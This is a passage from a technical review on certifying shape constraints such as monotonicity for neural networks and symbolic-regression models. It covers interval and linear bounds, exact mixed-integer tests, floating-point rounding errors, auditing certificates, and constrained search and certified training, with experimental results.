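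For tanh(2x) on [0.4, 0.6], the sum 2x has derivative p = 2, and the activation tanh has slope s ≈ 0.42 at the midpoint, so the function's derivative there is about 0.84. Across the interval, 2x differs from its midpoint value by at most 0.2, and the activation's slope differs from s by at most about 0.14. The function's derivative therefore stays within about 2 × 0.14 = 0.28 of 0.84. It is positive throughout the interval, so the function is increasing there.

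Haugen and colleagues used bounds up to fourth order to verify solutions of the heat and wave equations in one, two and three space dimensions. The networks had two to four hidden layers of 128 or 256 neurons. The total errors, in norms that average over space, were below 0.006 for the heat equation and 0.04 for the wave equation. As with the higher-order forms described earlier, using higher derivatives tightened the bounds considerably. For the starting state in the one-dimensional heat problem, a bound based on first derivatives was 44 times the estimated error, while one based on second derivatives was within 5% of it. The three-dimensional problems required grids of at least 500 million boxes.

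A *neural operator* takes a whole function as input, such as today's temperature field, and outputs a function. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) extends interval bound propagation and CROWN to these models. An ordinary verifier checks them only at grid points, so it can miss changes between those points. In one of the paper's examples, a ripple in the input is zero at all eight grid points but shifts the true output by 0.1 everywhere, while the output of the model's grid version doesn't change.

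On a one-dimensional test problem with slightly varying inputs, the interval bounds were 56 times as wide as the spread of sampled outputs, while the CROWN bounds were only 4.9 times as wide. Computing the CROWN bounds took about half an hour, compared with about half a second for the interval bounds.

The bounds are much tighter when the input function is fixed and only the position varies. Hsiang and colleagues used interval bounds to check a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For one six-hour forecast, they proved that the predicted temperature did not exceed 47.240 °C anywhere in a rectangle covering California. The highest value on the model's grid was 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor and did not account for rounding errors.

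This certificate covers every location in the rectangle, but only for a single starting state of the atmosphere. Hsiang and colleagues did not attempt to certify the model over a range of states, because the bounds loosen exponentially with network depth when the input varies. Shape constraints usually have to hold over a range of inputs, so it is hard to judge from a model's size alone what interval methods can check.

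### An exact test for monotonicity

In 2020, Liu and colleagues took a different approach to ReLU networks. They calculated the smallest slope exactly instead of bounding it. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), the slope in xᵢ is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼwⱼᵢsⱼ,

where sⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active and 0 if it is not. Interval arithmetic treats these values as independent. Liu and colleagues instead link each of them to the input x by two inequalities:

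- wⱼ·x + bⱼ ≤ uⱼsⱼ
- wⱼ·x + bⱼ ≥ lⱼ(1 − sⱼ).

Here lⱼ and uⱼ are the interval limits of the weighted sum. The upper inequality forces sⱼ to be 1 when the sum is positive, and the lower one forces it to be 0 when the sum is negative. Minimising the slope under these conditions is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the minimum is zero or more, the network is monotonic in xᵢ.

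In the two-neuron example on [−2, 1], the interval bound of −1 came from treating the neuron for x as active and the neuron for x + 1 as inactive. That combination requires both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −1, which is impossible, so the program excludes it and finds the true minimum, 0, without any cuts. The test can still be slightly pessimistic if several neurons switch at the same point, because sⱼ may then be either 0 or 1 for each of them.

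A solver for these problems also uses branch and bound, but it splits on the values of sⱼ instead of cutting the box. If it runs out of time, it still returns a valid lower bound on the slope, which may be enough for a certificate. On a 48-core computer, checking a COMPAS network with 100 neurons in its first layer took under 4 seconds. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 whole-number variables.

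For deeper networks, they cut the network into pairs of layers and tested each pair separately. If every pair is monotonically increasing, so is the whole network. The test can reject a valid network, though, because two decreasing functions in a row make an increasing one. Testing single layers would be simpler, but it would only check the signs of the weights and would accept far fewer networks.

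They combined the test with training in a loop:

1. Train the network with a penalty for negative slopes at 1,024 random points, drawn afresh at each training step.
2. Test the trained network.
3. If it fails, multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again.

For deep networks, training applied the penalty to each pair of layers to make the network more likely to pass the pairwise test. Only the final test provides the certificate.

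The resulting COMPAS networks had an average test accuracy of 68.8%. Networks of the same structure with only non-negative weights, which made them monotonic by design, averaged 67.3%. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a constrained input to the output had a negative product of weights, so a check of the signs alone could not have certified it.

### How hard the problem is

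Deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic is *co-NP-complete*. Wurm (2026) proves this in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* and notes that it was already known from research on rules extracted from networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For monotonicity, the proof is two inputs that violate the constraint. "Complete" means the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. The limits described earlier for NP-hard problems therefore apply here too.

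Checking whether the output stays within given limits is also co-NP-complete for these networks, so testing monotonicity is no harder in this sense, even though it involves derivatives. Wurm's proof also implies that an unmodified verifier for output limits can test monotonicity if the user restates the constraint in a suitable form.

As with polynomials, the number of inputs matters a lot. The neurons in a single hidden layer divide the input space into regions of constant slope. With 100 neurons, there are at most 5,051 regions for two inputs, few enough to check one by one, but up to about 8 × 10¹⁵ for the 13 inputs of the COMPAS model. The four-second result shows that a good solver can rule out most of these regions without checking them individually.

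The problem becomes harder if the weights are uncertain too, for example because a memory fault could change them. An unknown weight then multiplies an unknown value, so the conditions are no longer linear. Wurm shows that checking is then hard even for a network without non-linear activations, which is easy to check when the weights are fixed.

### The size of network that current tools can check

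The largest recent analyses use linear relaxation on graphics processors. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that ran DeepPoly on two image classifiers, ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and VGG-16 with 13.6 million. None of the earlier DeepPoly programs in the paper's comparison could finish analyzing either network, and the largest network any of them completed had about 968,000 neurons.

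Scepter computes the same bounds as before, but faster. Much of the work in a linear relaxation is deciding which coefficients can be nonzero and how to store them. This depends on how the network's layers connect, not on the weights or the input box, so Scepter does it once in advance and generates a program for that design. The program can then process any number of boxes. In tests, Scepter ran DeepPoly an average of 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, on the networks that both completed.

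Reusing this work is especially useful for splitting, where the program analyses the same network on many boxes. Singh and colleagues ran the same splitting procedure with Scepter and auto_LiRPA, allowing 25 seconds per property. Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

An analysis of 13.6 million neurons can finish without proving anything useful about the network, because the bounds may still be too loose. Checks on image classifiers are also usually much easier than checking a shape constraint. The standard test is whether the classification stays the same when every pixel of one image changes slightly, so the box is tiny, whereas the monotonicity constraint on the COMPAS model covers every combination of values of 13 features.

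Complete verifiers combine the bounds with an exact search, so they can in principle decide every case. Wurm lists three main designs: logic solvers extended with arithmetic, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound over propagated bounds. The annual verification competition compares complete verifiers. Because the problem is co-NP-complete, any of them may run out of time even on a fairly small network.

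The tests by Eiras and colleagues indicate the practical scale of checking derivative constraints over a whole domain better than the figures for image classifiers do. Their Burgers network had only two inputs and 160 hidden neurons, yet bounding its residual to within a factor of six of the largest sampled value took more than three days. A monotonicity check needs only first derivatives, which are easier to bound. It can also stop as soon as every piece has a slope of zero or more, so a network whose slopes stay well above zero may need far fewer pieces.

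## Rounding errors and other ways a certificate can be wrong

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds most of its results. Double precision, the usual format in scientific software, keeps 53 binary digits of each number, or about 16 decimal digits. Neural networks often run in single precision (float32), which keeps 24 binary digits, or about 7 decimal digits. By default, the processor rounds each result to the nearest number that the format can store. If rounding raises a lower limit or lowers an upper one, the interval can exclude values that the function takes.

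### A lower limit of exactly zero

A monotonicity check depends on the sign of one number, so a rounding error can reverse its verdict. Suppose that a derivative's formula is x − 1 − c + c, where c = 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) and x lies in [0, 1]. The two large terms cancel, so the derivative is really x − 1, and the function decreases. In double precision, a program working from left to right computes the lower limit like this:

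1. 0 − 1 = −1.
2. −1 − 2⁵³ = −(2⁵³ + 1). Double-precision numbers of this size are 2 apart, so the processor can't store this one and rounds it to −2⁵³.
3. −2⁵³ + 2⁵³ = 0.

The computed lower limit is exactly 0, so the program certifies that a decreasing function never decreases.

*Outward rounding* prevents this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Step 2 then gives −(2⁵³ + 2) and step 3 gives −2, which is below the true minimum of −1. The constraint is now undecided. Every computed interval contains the interval that exact arithmetic would give, so the inclusion theorem holds again.

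Rounding errors also matter when refuting a constraint. At x = 0, outward rounding puts this derivative in [−2, 0], which doesn't prove that it is negative because the interval includes 0. Repeating the calculation with more digits gives −1, which is enough to prove it.

Most processors can switch to rounding up or down. If a program can't control this, it can round to the nearest number and then step outward to the next one. *Certified pandigital approximations of π, γ, δ and e* (2026) uses this method, which works because the true result always lies between the two neighbours of the rounded one.

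Stepping also widens results that were already exact, which matters when the limit is zero. For 3(x − 1)² on [0, 2], the square has a lower limit of 0, and multiplying it by 3 gives exactly 0. Rounding down leaves the result at 0, which certifies the constraint. Stepping outward lowers it to about −5 × 10⁻³²⁴, which leaves the constraint undecided. A program can avoid this by not stepping after a multiplication by zero.

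Constants can have rounding errors too. Double precision can't store 0.1 exactly, so if a formula's constant is exactly 0.1, the program must use a narrow interval that contains it. If the model uses the stored number, that number is the exact constant and needs no interval.

### Functions from a maths library

The floating-point standard requires the nearest possible result for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, but not for exp or tanh. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), the MUSL library guarantees a correctly rounded square root but only small errors for other functions, while CORE-MATH rounds its functions correctly and uses algorithms with formal proofs. Moving each bound outward by one floating-point number is therefore safe for exp with CORE-MATH but may not be with MUSL.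 One can also measure a library's errors and widen the intervals to cover them, but the certificate then depends on that measurement. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* explicitly states such an assumption.

A program can avoid the library by summing a series and bounding the terms it leaves out. For exp(0.5), the first four terms, 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.02083, add up to about 1.6458. The remaining terms are all positive and add at most 0.0029, so exp(0.5) lies in [1.6458, 1.6488]. More terms give a narrower interval. *Three Conjectures on Binary Channels for the Doubly Symmetric Binary Source* (2026) encloses exp this way, using fractions instead of floating-point numbers and rounding each endpoint outward to a multiple of 10⁻⁹. It then builds tanh from exponentials.

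For large |y|, *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) bounds tanh y without a series, because tanh y is within 2·exp(−2|y|) of 1 or −1. This bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ at y = 10. The paper computes the sigmoid as (1 + tanh(u/2))/2, which halves the error in the tanh value.

Replacing an activation with a polynomial and a guaranteed error bound is also sound, but it can give wide intervals. *Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning* (Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues) encloses tanh on [−2, 2] in [−4.306, 4.306] with one polynomial and in [−1.378, 1.378] with three. The true range is [−0.964, 0.964]. Because tanh never decreases, evaluating it at both ends with a certified library gives almost exactly that range. A polynomial is more useful when later steps need to track how the output depends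 on the input, as in a Taylor model.

A missing enclosure can leave part of a model uncertified. *SPA* (2026) replaces activation functions with polynomials so that a network can run on encrypted data. For one SiLU replacement, the largest sampled error was 1.78 × 10⁻⁴, and outward-rounded intervals proved that the error is at most 1.96 × 10⁻⁴. The checking program had no enclosure for erf, which the activation function GELU uses, so the error of the GELU replacement was only estimated by sampling.

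### The formula and the deployed program

Even a correct certificate for the formula may not cover the program that evaluates it. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always rises with x, but Manino and colleagues show that it can fall in float32:

| Input | Float32 output |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

Between 8 and 16, float32 numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart, and the second input is three of these steps above 15. Adding 1 takes it past 16, where the spacing doubles, so the processor must round the three steps to two or four. It rounds to four, which makes the denominator too large and the quotient too small. The output drops by only 6 × 10⁻⁸, but a rule that requires an output of at least 0.9375 would accept the smaller input and reject the larger one.

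Precision and the order of operations can also change the output. Evaluated from left to right in float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. It equals 1 in double precision, or in float32 if the program subtracts before adding 1. An interval check in double precision returns [1, 1], which is correct for the formula but excludes the float32 result of 0.

The order of operations often depends on the hardware and may change between runs. *TAO* (2025) lists changes in summation order, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling among the causes of differing results. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that an outward-rounded interval computed in one order can exclude an output that another order produces. If the program always uses one known order, outward-rounded intervals computed in that order at the program's own precision contain its output, because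 the nearest stored number to each exact result always lies between that result rounded down and rounded up.

The same paper tested eight neural-network verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in double precision but only 0.11% in float32. Another network's accuracy on a graphics processor rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the network processed ten images at a time instead of one. All eight verifiers missed the behaviour that depended on precision. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound.

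Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that certifies when small changes to an image will not change its classification. The certifier calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, so its own rounding can't explain any false certificates. For three normally trained networks, Murray's search found no false certificates for test images at the standard tolerances. Murray then altered the weights of one network to magnify its rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The difference between a network's formula and the program that runs it therefore seems most dangerous when the model comes from an untrusted source.

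Murray accounts for rounding error by bounding how far the float32 output can differ from the exact one and requiring that much extra margin. This reduced the share of images certified from 95.74% to 95.50% on the handwritten digits, and from 46.12% to 18.90% on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Using measurements from a double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%.

The same idea works for shape constraints. If the program's output is always within η of the formula's value, and the formula meets output limits tightened by η, then the program meets the original limits. For monotonicity, suppose the formula's slope is at least m > 0. Raising the input by d raises the formula's value by at least m·d, and rounding errors at the two inputs can cancel at most 2η of this, so the program's output can't fall if d is at least 2η/m. For SoftSign between 14 and 16, the float32 output can't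 fall when the input rises by at least 0.0001.

If a function has only one input, a tester can try every float32 number in the interval. There are about 1.07 billion from 0 to 2. Longer programs with several inputs would need tools that analyze floating-point code, but these are not yet reliable. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 neural-network examples. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples and incorrect verdicts on 3%.

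### A Gaussian process with a guaranteed shape

A *Gaussian process* model gives a probability distribution over curves instead of a single fitted curve. *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions* (Jensen, 2026) restricts this distribution to curves that satisfy a shape constraint over a whole interval, and accounts for rounding when checking the constraint.

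Each curve is a constant plus a weighted sum of sine waves. For monotonicity, Jensen writes it as g(x) + γ·h(x), where h is a fixed function whose slope is positive throughout the interval. The curve never falls exactly when γ ≥ τ, where

τ = the maximum of −g′(x)/h′(x) over the interval.

For example, if g has slope −0.3 at a point where h has slope 1, then γ must be at least 0.3 to compensate.

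If the program computed τ slightly too low, it would admit curves that fall somewhere. It therefore encloses τ between two limits with outward rounding, narrows the gap to a chosen tolerance, and uses the upper limit in place of τ. This excludes a few valid curves but admits no invalid ones. To find the limits for monotonicity, the program first bounds the ratio directly. If that doesn't work, it locates every possible peak by finding the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients it treats as exact fractions.

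When the program can't reach the tolerance for a curve, it reports a failure. Silently rejecting the curve would add a restriction that isn't part of the model.

Jensen applied the method to 221 laser measurements of mercury in the air near a geothermal power station. The concentration is proportional to the curve's slope, so the slope can't be negative. At a distance of 503 metres, the average estimate was −42 nanograms per cubic metre without the constraint and 12 with it. The guarantee treats the coefficients of g as exact and doesn't cover rounding in the earlier matrix calculations. Errors there affect how probable each curve is, but not the threshold a given curve has to meet.

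### Ordinary mistakes

Programming mistakes probably cause more false certificates than rounding does. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that converting a network between file formats can change what it computes, as can a mismatch in preprocessing or number format. The certificate may then be valid for a different function from the intended one.

| Mistake | How it shows |
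|---|---|
| Wrong derivative code | The slope between two sampled points lies outside the derivative's enclosure |
| Box in the wrong units | Measurements that belong to the domain fall outside the box |
| Preprocessing left out | The formula and the deployed program give different outputs for the same raw input |
| Coefficients rounded for printing | The outputs agree to only a few digits |
| Undefined operation silently replaced | The output jumps at isolated inputs, where ordinary division or logarithm gives an error |
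| Error value used as a limit | The program certifies boxes with known violations |

Rounding a printed coefficient can change the result of the check. Suppose the fitted function is x³ − 3x² + 2.9996x and a report prints the last coefficient as 3.00. The printed function never decreases, but the fitted one has a slope of −0.0004 at x = 1.

The last mistake in the table comes from how computers handle "not a number", the value that results from operations such as 0/0. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with this value is false. If the code rejects a box when its lower limit is below zero and otherwise certifies it, it will certify a box whose lower limit is "not a number". The code should certify a box only when "lower limit ≥ 0" is true.

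A certificate can also be wrong because a value used as an upper bound is too low. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of robustness certificates, describes programs that estimate a network's sensitivity by approaching the true value from below. If they stop early, the estimate is too low, so the certificate guarantees more robustness than it should.

### Auditing a certificate

An auditor needs the deployed model, the box, the constraint, and the certified pieces with their bounds. The following checks start with the cheapest:

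1. Run the checked formula and the deployed program on the same raw inputs, including real measurements, and compare the outputs.
2. Sample points in every piece. Each output must lie in that piece's output enclosure. For derivatives, take two points that differ in one input and check that the slope between them lies in the enclosure. Apart from rounding in the sample itself, a single value outside proves that the enclosure is wrong.
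3. Give the checker a function with a known violation, such as x³ − 3x² + 2.9999x on [0, 2]. It must not certify this function as non-decreasing.
4. Repeat the calculation with more digits. If the program rounds correctly, the new enclosures of the same pieces should lie inside the old ones.
5. Recheck the saved pieces with independent software.
6. For high-stakes uses, check the certificate in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules.

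A second program can recheck the pieces with less work than it took to find them. Bisection needed 19 interval evaluations to certify the cubic's slope, but rechecking the 10 final pieces takes only 10. The second program must also confirm that the pieces cover the whole box, which it can do by following the saved cuts. It should use different derivative code and a different maths library, or it may repeat the first program's mistakes.

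*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* computes its certificates in ordinary double precision, then rechecks most of them with outward rounding. *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families* prints its complete checking program and defines its decimal parameters as exact fractions, so anyone can rerun the same check.

Even when a proof assistant is used, an auditor still has to check which parts the proof covers. George and colleagues' system, TorchLean, uses one definition of a network to run it, differentiate it and bound its output. The proof assistant Lean checks certificates from other programs against that definition, but the proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors. Murray proved the theory behind the float32 certificates in another proof assistant, Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate program of about 2,000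 lines of Python that has no such proof. In Murray's tests, its exact-arithmetic part reproduced the results of an earlier, formally verified certifier on three networks.

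## Using the check while a model is being trained or searched for

Checking only finished models wastes effort if most of them fail. When Haider and colleagues ran an ordinary symbolic regression search on data from 13 physics formulas, between 63% and 94% of the final models violated at least one constraint, depending on how noisy the data were. A search that checks candidates as it runs can favour models that pass.

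### Four ways to use the verdict

The verdict on a candidate can affect an evolutionary search in four ways.

The simplest method is to reject candidates that fail the check. The program computes bounds on each candidate's output and derivatives, and assigns the worst possible error to any candidate it can't show to satisfy the constraints. In the version that Kronberger and colleagues used, candidates compete in groups of five to become parents, so a rejected candidate can win only if the whole group was rejected. Rejecting a candidate saves the time needed to calculate its prediction error. But the method treats a candidate that narrowly fails the same as one that fails badly, so the search can lose useful parts of formulas.

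The search can also keep two populations, one of certified candidates ranked by prediction error and one of the remaining candidates ranked by the size of their violation. Each new candidate joins the population it qualifies for, so one that narrowly fails can survive and produce certified descendants.

The program can also add a penalty for the violation to the prediction error, but the user then has to choose the penalty's weight. If the weight is too small, the search accepts violations, and if it is very large, the penalty works like rejection.

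Finally, the search can treat violation as a second objective alongside error. It then returns a *Pareto front*, the set of models that no other model matches or beats on every objective. The user doesn't need to choose a weight and can see how much satisfying each constraint reduces accuracy.

All of these except rejection need a measure of the violation. Haider and colleagues take the distance by which the enclosure extends past the permitted limits. This includes the excess width, so it can rank candidates wrongly. Here are three formulas that should never decrease on [0, 2]:

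| Formula | Enclosure of the slope | Measured violation | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ − 3x² + 4x | [−8, 16] | 8 | never decreases |
| (x − 1)³ + (x − 1) + 2 | [1, 4] | 0 | same function as above |
| (x − 1)³ − (x − 1) | [−1, 2] | 1 | decreases near x = 1 |

The first formula is valid, but its measured violation is eight times that of the third, which is invalid. Rejecting every formula that fails the check would leave only the second. Whichever method the program uses, the search favours formulas that are easy to bound.

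### The 2021 experiment

Kronberger and colleagues tested three searches with and without constraints. Two build expression trees and reject uncertified candidates, and one of these also fits the numbers in each candidate by least squares. The third, the Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm (ITEA), searches only for formulas of the fixed form described earlier. Its constrained version keeps two populations.

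The test problems included 19 known formulas, three from fluid dynamics and 16 from physics. Each formula gave two data sets of 100 training points, one without noise and one with a little noise. Four real data sets covered static and dynamic friction, the stress in hot aluminium under compression, and the fuel efficiency of cars. Each search ran 30 times on each of the 42 data sets.

The researchers tested every final model at a million random points and counted it as invalid if it broke a constraint at any of them. Without constraints, none of the searches produced valid models in every run. They succeeded mainly on the easiest problems, where they rediscovered the original formula, and even slight noise made rediscovery less likely. With constraints, the searches usually found valid models.

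The constraints often made predictions on new data less accurate, and they slowed every search:

| Search | Data sets where constraints increased the test error | Run time with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based | 27 of 42 | about 5 times as long |
| Tree-based with fitted numbers | 32 of 42 | about 5 times as long |
| ITEA | 19 of 42 | about twice as long |

Some of the increases in error were large. The study measures error as a percentage of the variance in the outputs, so a model that always predicts the average has an error of 100%. On the aluminium data, the median error of the plain tree-based search rose from 8% to 34%. On static friction it rose from 7% to 10%, and some constrained runs returned a constant. However, many unconstrained friction models had poles at temperatures near zero, outside the range of the training data, and the constrained models extrapolated more sensibly.

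Building and bounding each candidate's derivatives took most of the extra time. Calculating the prediction error on only 100 training points is quick, so the derivative work adds noticeably to the total running time. The slowdown was smaller on larger data sets.

For each of the 19 known formulas, the correct answer satisfies every constraint, so the constraints rule out only wrong answers. The higher errors must therefore come from how the searches handled the constraints. Kronberger and colleagues suggest three possible causes: slower convergence, a loss of diversity in the population, and the rejection of valid models because their bounds were too wide. They could not determine which mattered most. The three are connected, because wide bounds lead to more rejections, which leave fewer candidates to build on.

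The results for ITEA suggest that discarding uncertified candidates causes much of the increase in error under constraints. ITEA keeps these candidates, and constraints increased its error on the fewest data sets. This evidence is fairly weak because ITEA also searches a different set of formulas. Constraints lowered ITEA's median error on 11 of the 19 formula problems with noise but on only 3 of the 19 without noise, which suggests that constraints help more when the data are less reliable.

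Fitting the numbers in each candidate may have added to the problem. The least-squares step ignores the constraints, so it can turn a valid candidate into an invalid one just before the check. This could explain why the search with fitted numbers lost accuracy on the most data sets.

### Keeping candidates that fail

In a follow-up study, Haider and colleagues compared rejection with two searches that treat each constraint as a separate objective. NSGA-II ranks candidates by Pareto front, while MOEA/D splits the problem into many smaller ones that weight the objectives differently. They tested four noise levels, the highest with the same variance as the outputs. Every model from the plain search with rejection satisfied the constraints at 100,000 test points, as did at least 98.4% of the models from the other two searches. The journal version, *Shape-constrained multi-objective genetic programming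 for symbolic regression* (2023), also reports mostly valid models.

The study counts how often the best constrained method beat the best unconstrained one. It did so on 2 of the 13 problems without noise and on 9 to 12 of them with noise. But this compares the best of five constrained methods with the best of only three unconstrained ones, which favours the constrained side. A fairer comparison sets each constrained search against the same unconstrained tree-based search. The published median errors give these counts:

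| Noise | Problems where rejection reduced the error | Problems where NSGA-II had a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 10% | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 30% | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| 100% | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Without noise, rejection never helped, but NSGA-II often did better than the unconstrained search while using the same interval bounds as rejection. Rejection therefore seems likely to have caused much of the loss of accuracy in 2021. Wide bounds may still have contributed, because NSGA-II can return a valid model that the interval check fails to certify. The two searches also select candidates differently, and Haider and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the multi-objective searches and the best single-objective one.

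The effect of constraints on extrapolation depended heavily on the problem. On 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴) with 30% noise, rejecting models that violated the constraints cut the median error of the tree-based search from 377% to 9%. On another function, which peaks at (1, 2.5), constraints raised the error on noise-free data from 28% to 266%. All four interval-based searches had about this error, which suggests that they fell back on the same trivial model, probably a constant. Constrained polynomials fitted without intervals had an error of 6.6%.

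The position of the turning points probably explains this difference. The second function must rise up to x = 1 and fall beyond it, so a fitted formula fails if its peak is even slightly off, while a constant passes. The first function turns at zero, as does any formula built from x² and y². Leaving a narrow gap around an expected peak, as suggested earlier, would make the constraint much easier to meet.

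Giving each constraint its own objective can produce many objectives, such as ten for the physics formula with nine inputs. Haider therefore compared NSGA-II with NSGA-III, which is designed for more than three objectives. NSGA-III had slightly lower median errors on all nine problems reported, but the differences were not statistically significant. It was also faster on all nine, taking 38 minutes instead of 66 on one.

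### Samples, penalties and changing weights

In a 2022 comparison, Haider and colleagues found that checking constraints at sampled points worked better for extrapolation, while interval bounds worked better with very noisy data. Interval bounds may help with noise because they favour formulas with fewer repeated inputs, which are simpler and less able to fit noise. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) makes the related point that removing invalid expressions with intervals can reduce the effective complexity of the search. However, favouring formulas with fewer repeated inputs could exclude the correct formula when the data are good enough to find it.

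Martinek and colleagues bring constraints into the fitting step, which otherwise ignores them. Their program first fits a candidate's numbers to the data alone. If the fit is good enough, it continues fitting with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared violations at a few sampled points. They compared this method with a search that uses violations only to select candidates and with one that ignores constraints.

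The penalty helped when data were scarce. With only eight noisy points from a bell-shaped curve, the search with the penalty found the original formula significantly more often than either alternative. With 12 points, both constrained searches beat the unconstrained one. There were no significant differences with four or five points, or when noise was added to the full data sets. The penalty was never significantly worse, so it seems a fairly safe addition, although checking sampled points can't certify the result.

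The weight of a penalty can also change during the search. In *Comparing Constraint Evaluation Methods for Shape-Constrained Regression*, Haider, Bachinger and colleagues (2025) start with a low weight so that the search can explore widely, then raise it in steps. They do this to keep the search from stalling before it finds a good valid model, a particular risk when the program discards most early candidates.

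These methods are hard to compare across studies because the set-ups differ. Constrained polynomials gave the best results in the 2021 experiment but ranked among the worst in the follow-up study, where the researchers changed how they chose the settings for both kinds of method. Bachinger and colleagues note that no established benchmark existed and that many studies covered only practical applications. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression: Real-World Applications in Magnetization, Extrusion and Data Validation*, for example, describes uses in modelling magnetisation curves and twin-screw extruders. The 2025 benchmark adapts a standard collection of physics formulas and measures accuracy, the number of violated constraints, extrapolation and the effect of noise. It has a Python interface for testing any regression model.

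### Training a network on its own bounds

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors. Interval bounds are computed from the weights with simple arithmetic, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects them. It can then include the bounds in the loss and tighten them by adjusting the weights.

Researchers have developed this method mainly for image classifiers, where it is known as *certified training*. The network gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. The box around a training image lets every colour value change by up to ε, for example 2/255 of its full range. If mᵢ is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds that of class i, the usual loss is

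log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)).

Certified training replaces each mᵢ in the loss, the correct class's lead over another class, with its lower bound over the box. Suppose the correct class leads two others by 3 and 2 on the original image, but the lower bounds are −1 and 0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.17, and the loss computed from the bounds is 1.46. The second loss is at least as large as the true loss anywhere in the box, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

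For a shape constraint, the program could add a penalty such as max(0, −L) to the prediction error, where L is the lower limit of the slope's enclosure. A small example shows how this makes a network easier to certify and why it can cost accuracy. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − v·ReLU(x)

on [−2, 1]. With v = 1, this is the earlier two-neuron network, which rises and then levels off at 1. It never decreases for any v up to 1, but interval arithmetic bounds its slope by [−v, 1]. The penalty therefore pushes v towards zero, even though v = 1 is valid. At v = 0 the check succeeds, but the function no longer levels off and reaches 2 at x = 1.

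A network with another hidden layer can avoid this loss. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + 1)) equals f with v = 1, but x occurs only once in it. Interval arithmetic gives its exact output range, [0, 1], and bounds its slope by [0, 1], which proves that it never decreases. Training on bounds can lead to a form of the function that is easier to certify, much as completing the square did for the cubic.

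Training usually starts with a very small box and widens it gradually. In an untrained network, the bounds can grow many times wider at each layer, so a full-sized box would produce a huge loss from the start. The easiest way to reduce this loss may be to shrink the weights until the output is nearly constant. The original method widened the box over hundreds of passes through the data, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. It also combined two losses,

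κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(loss from the bounds),

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 as the box grew. Later research introduced special starting weights and other changes that shortened this schedule.

Plain intervals usually work better for training than tighter bounds such as linear relaxation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to interval bounds changing more smoothly as the weights change. For example, the common rule for choosing λ in linear relaxation switches λ from 0 to 1 when u becomes larger than |l|, so a tiny change in one weight can make the bound jump. Training may also remove much of the excess width in the interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that networks trained on intervals have bounds that stay tighter from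 layer to layer.

### The accuracy that certified training costs

Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to certify but less accurate on ordinary images. The best current methods therefore combine the bounds with *adversarial training*, in which the program searches each box for a high-loss input and trains the network on it. The search may miss the worst input, so it gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss, while the interval bounds give an upper limit. One method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two losses. Another, SABR, computes interval bounds on a smaller box around the input that the search found. Neither method guarantees anything about the full box, so the finished network still needs a separate check.

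De Palma's results on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs mentioned earlier, show the trade-off. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images for which a verifier proves that the network stays correct throughout the box. De Palma measured it on the first 500 test images:

| Size of change, ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial only | 88.2% | 1.2% |
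| 2/255 | Adversarial and interval bounds | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial only | 78.2% | 0.0% |
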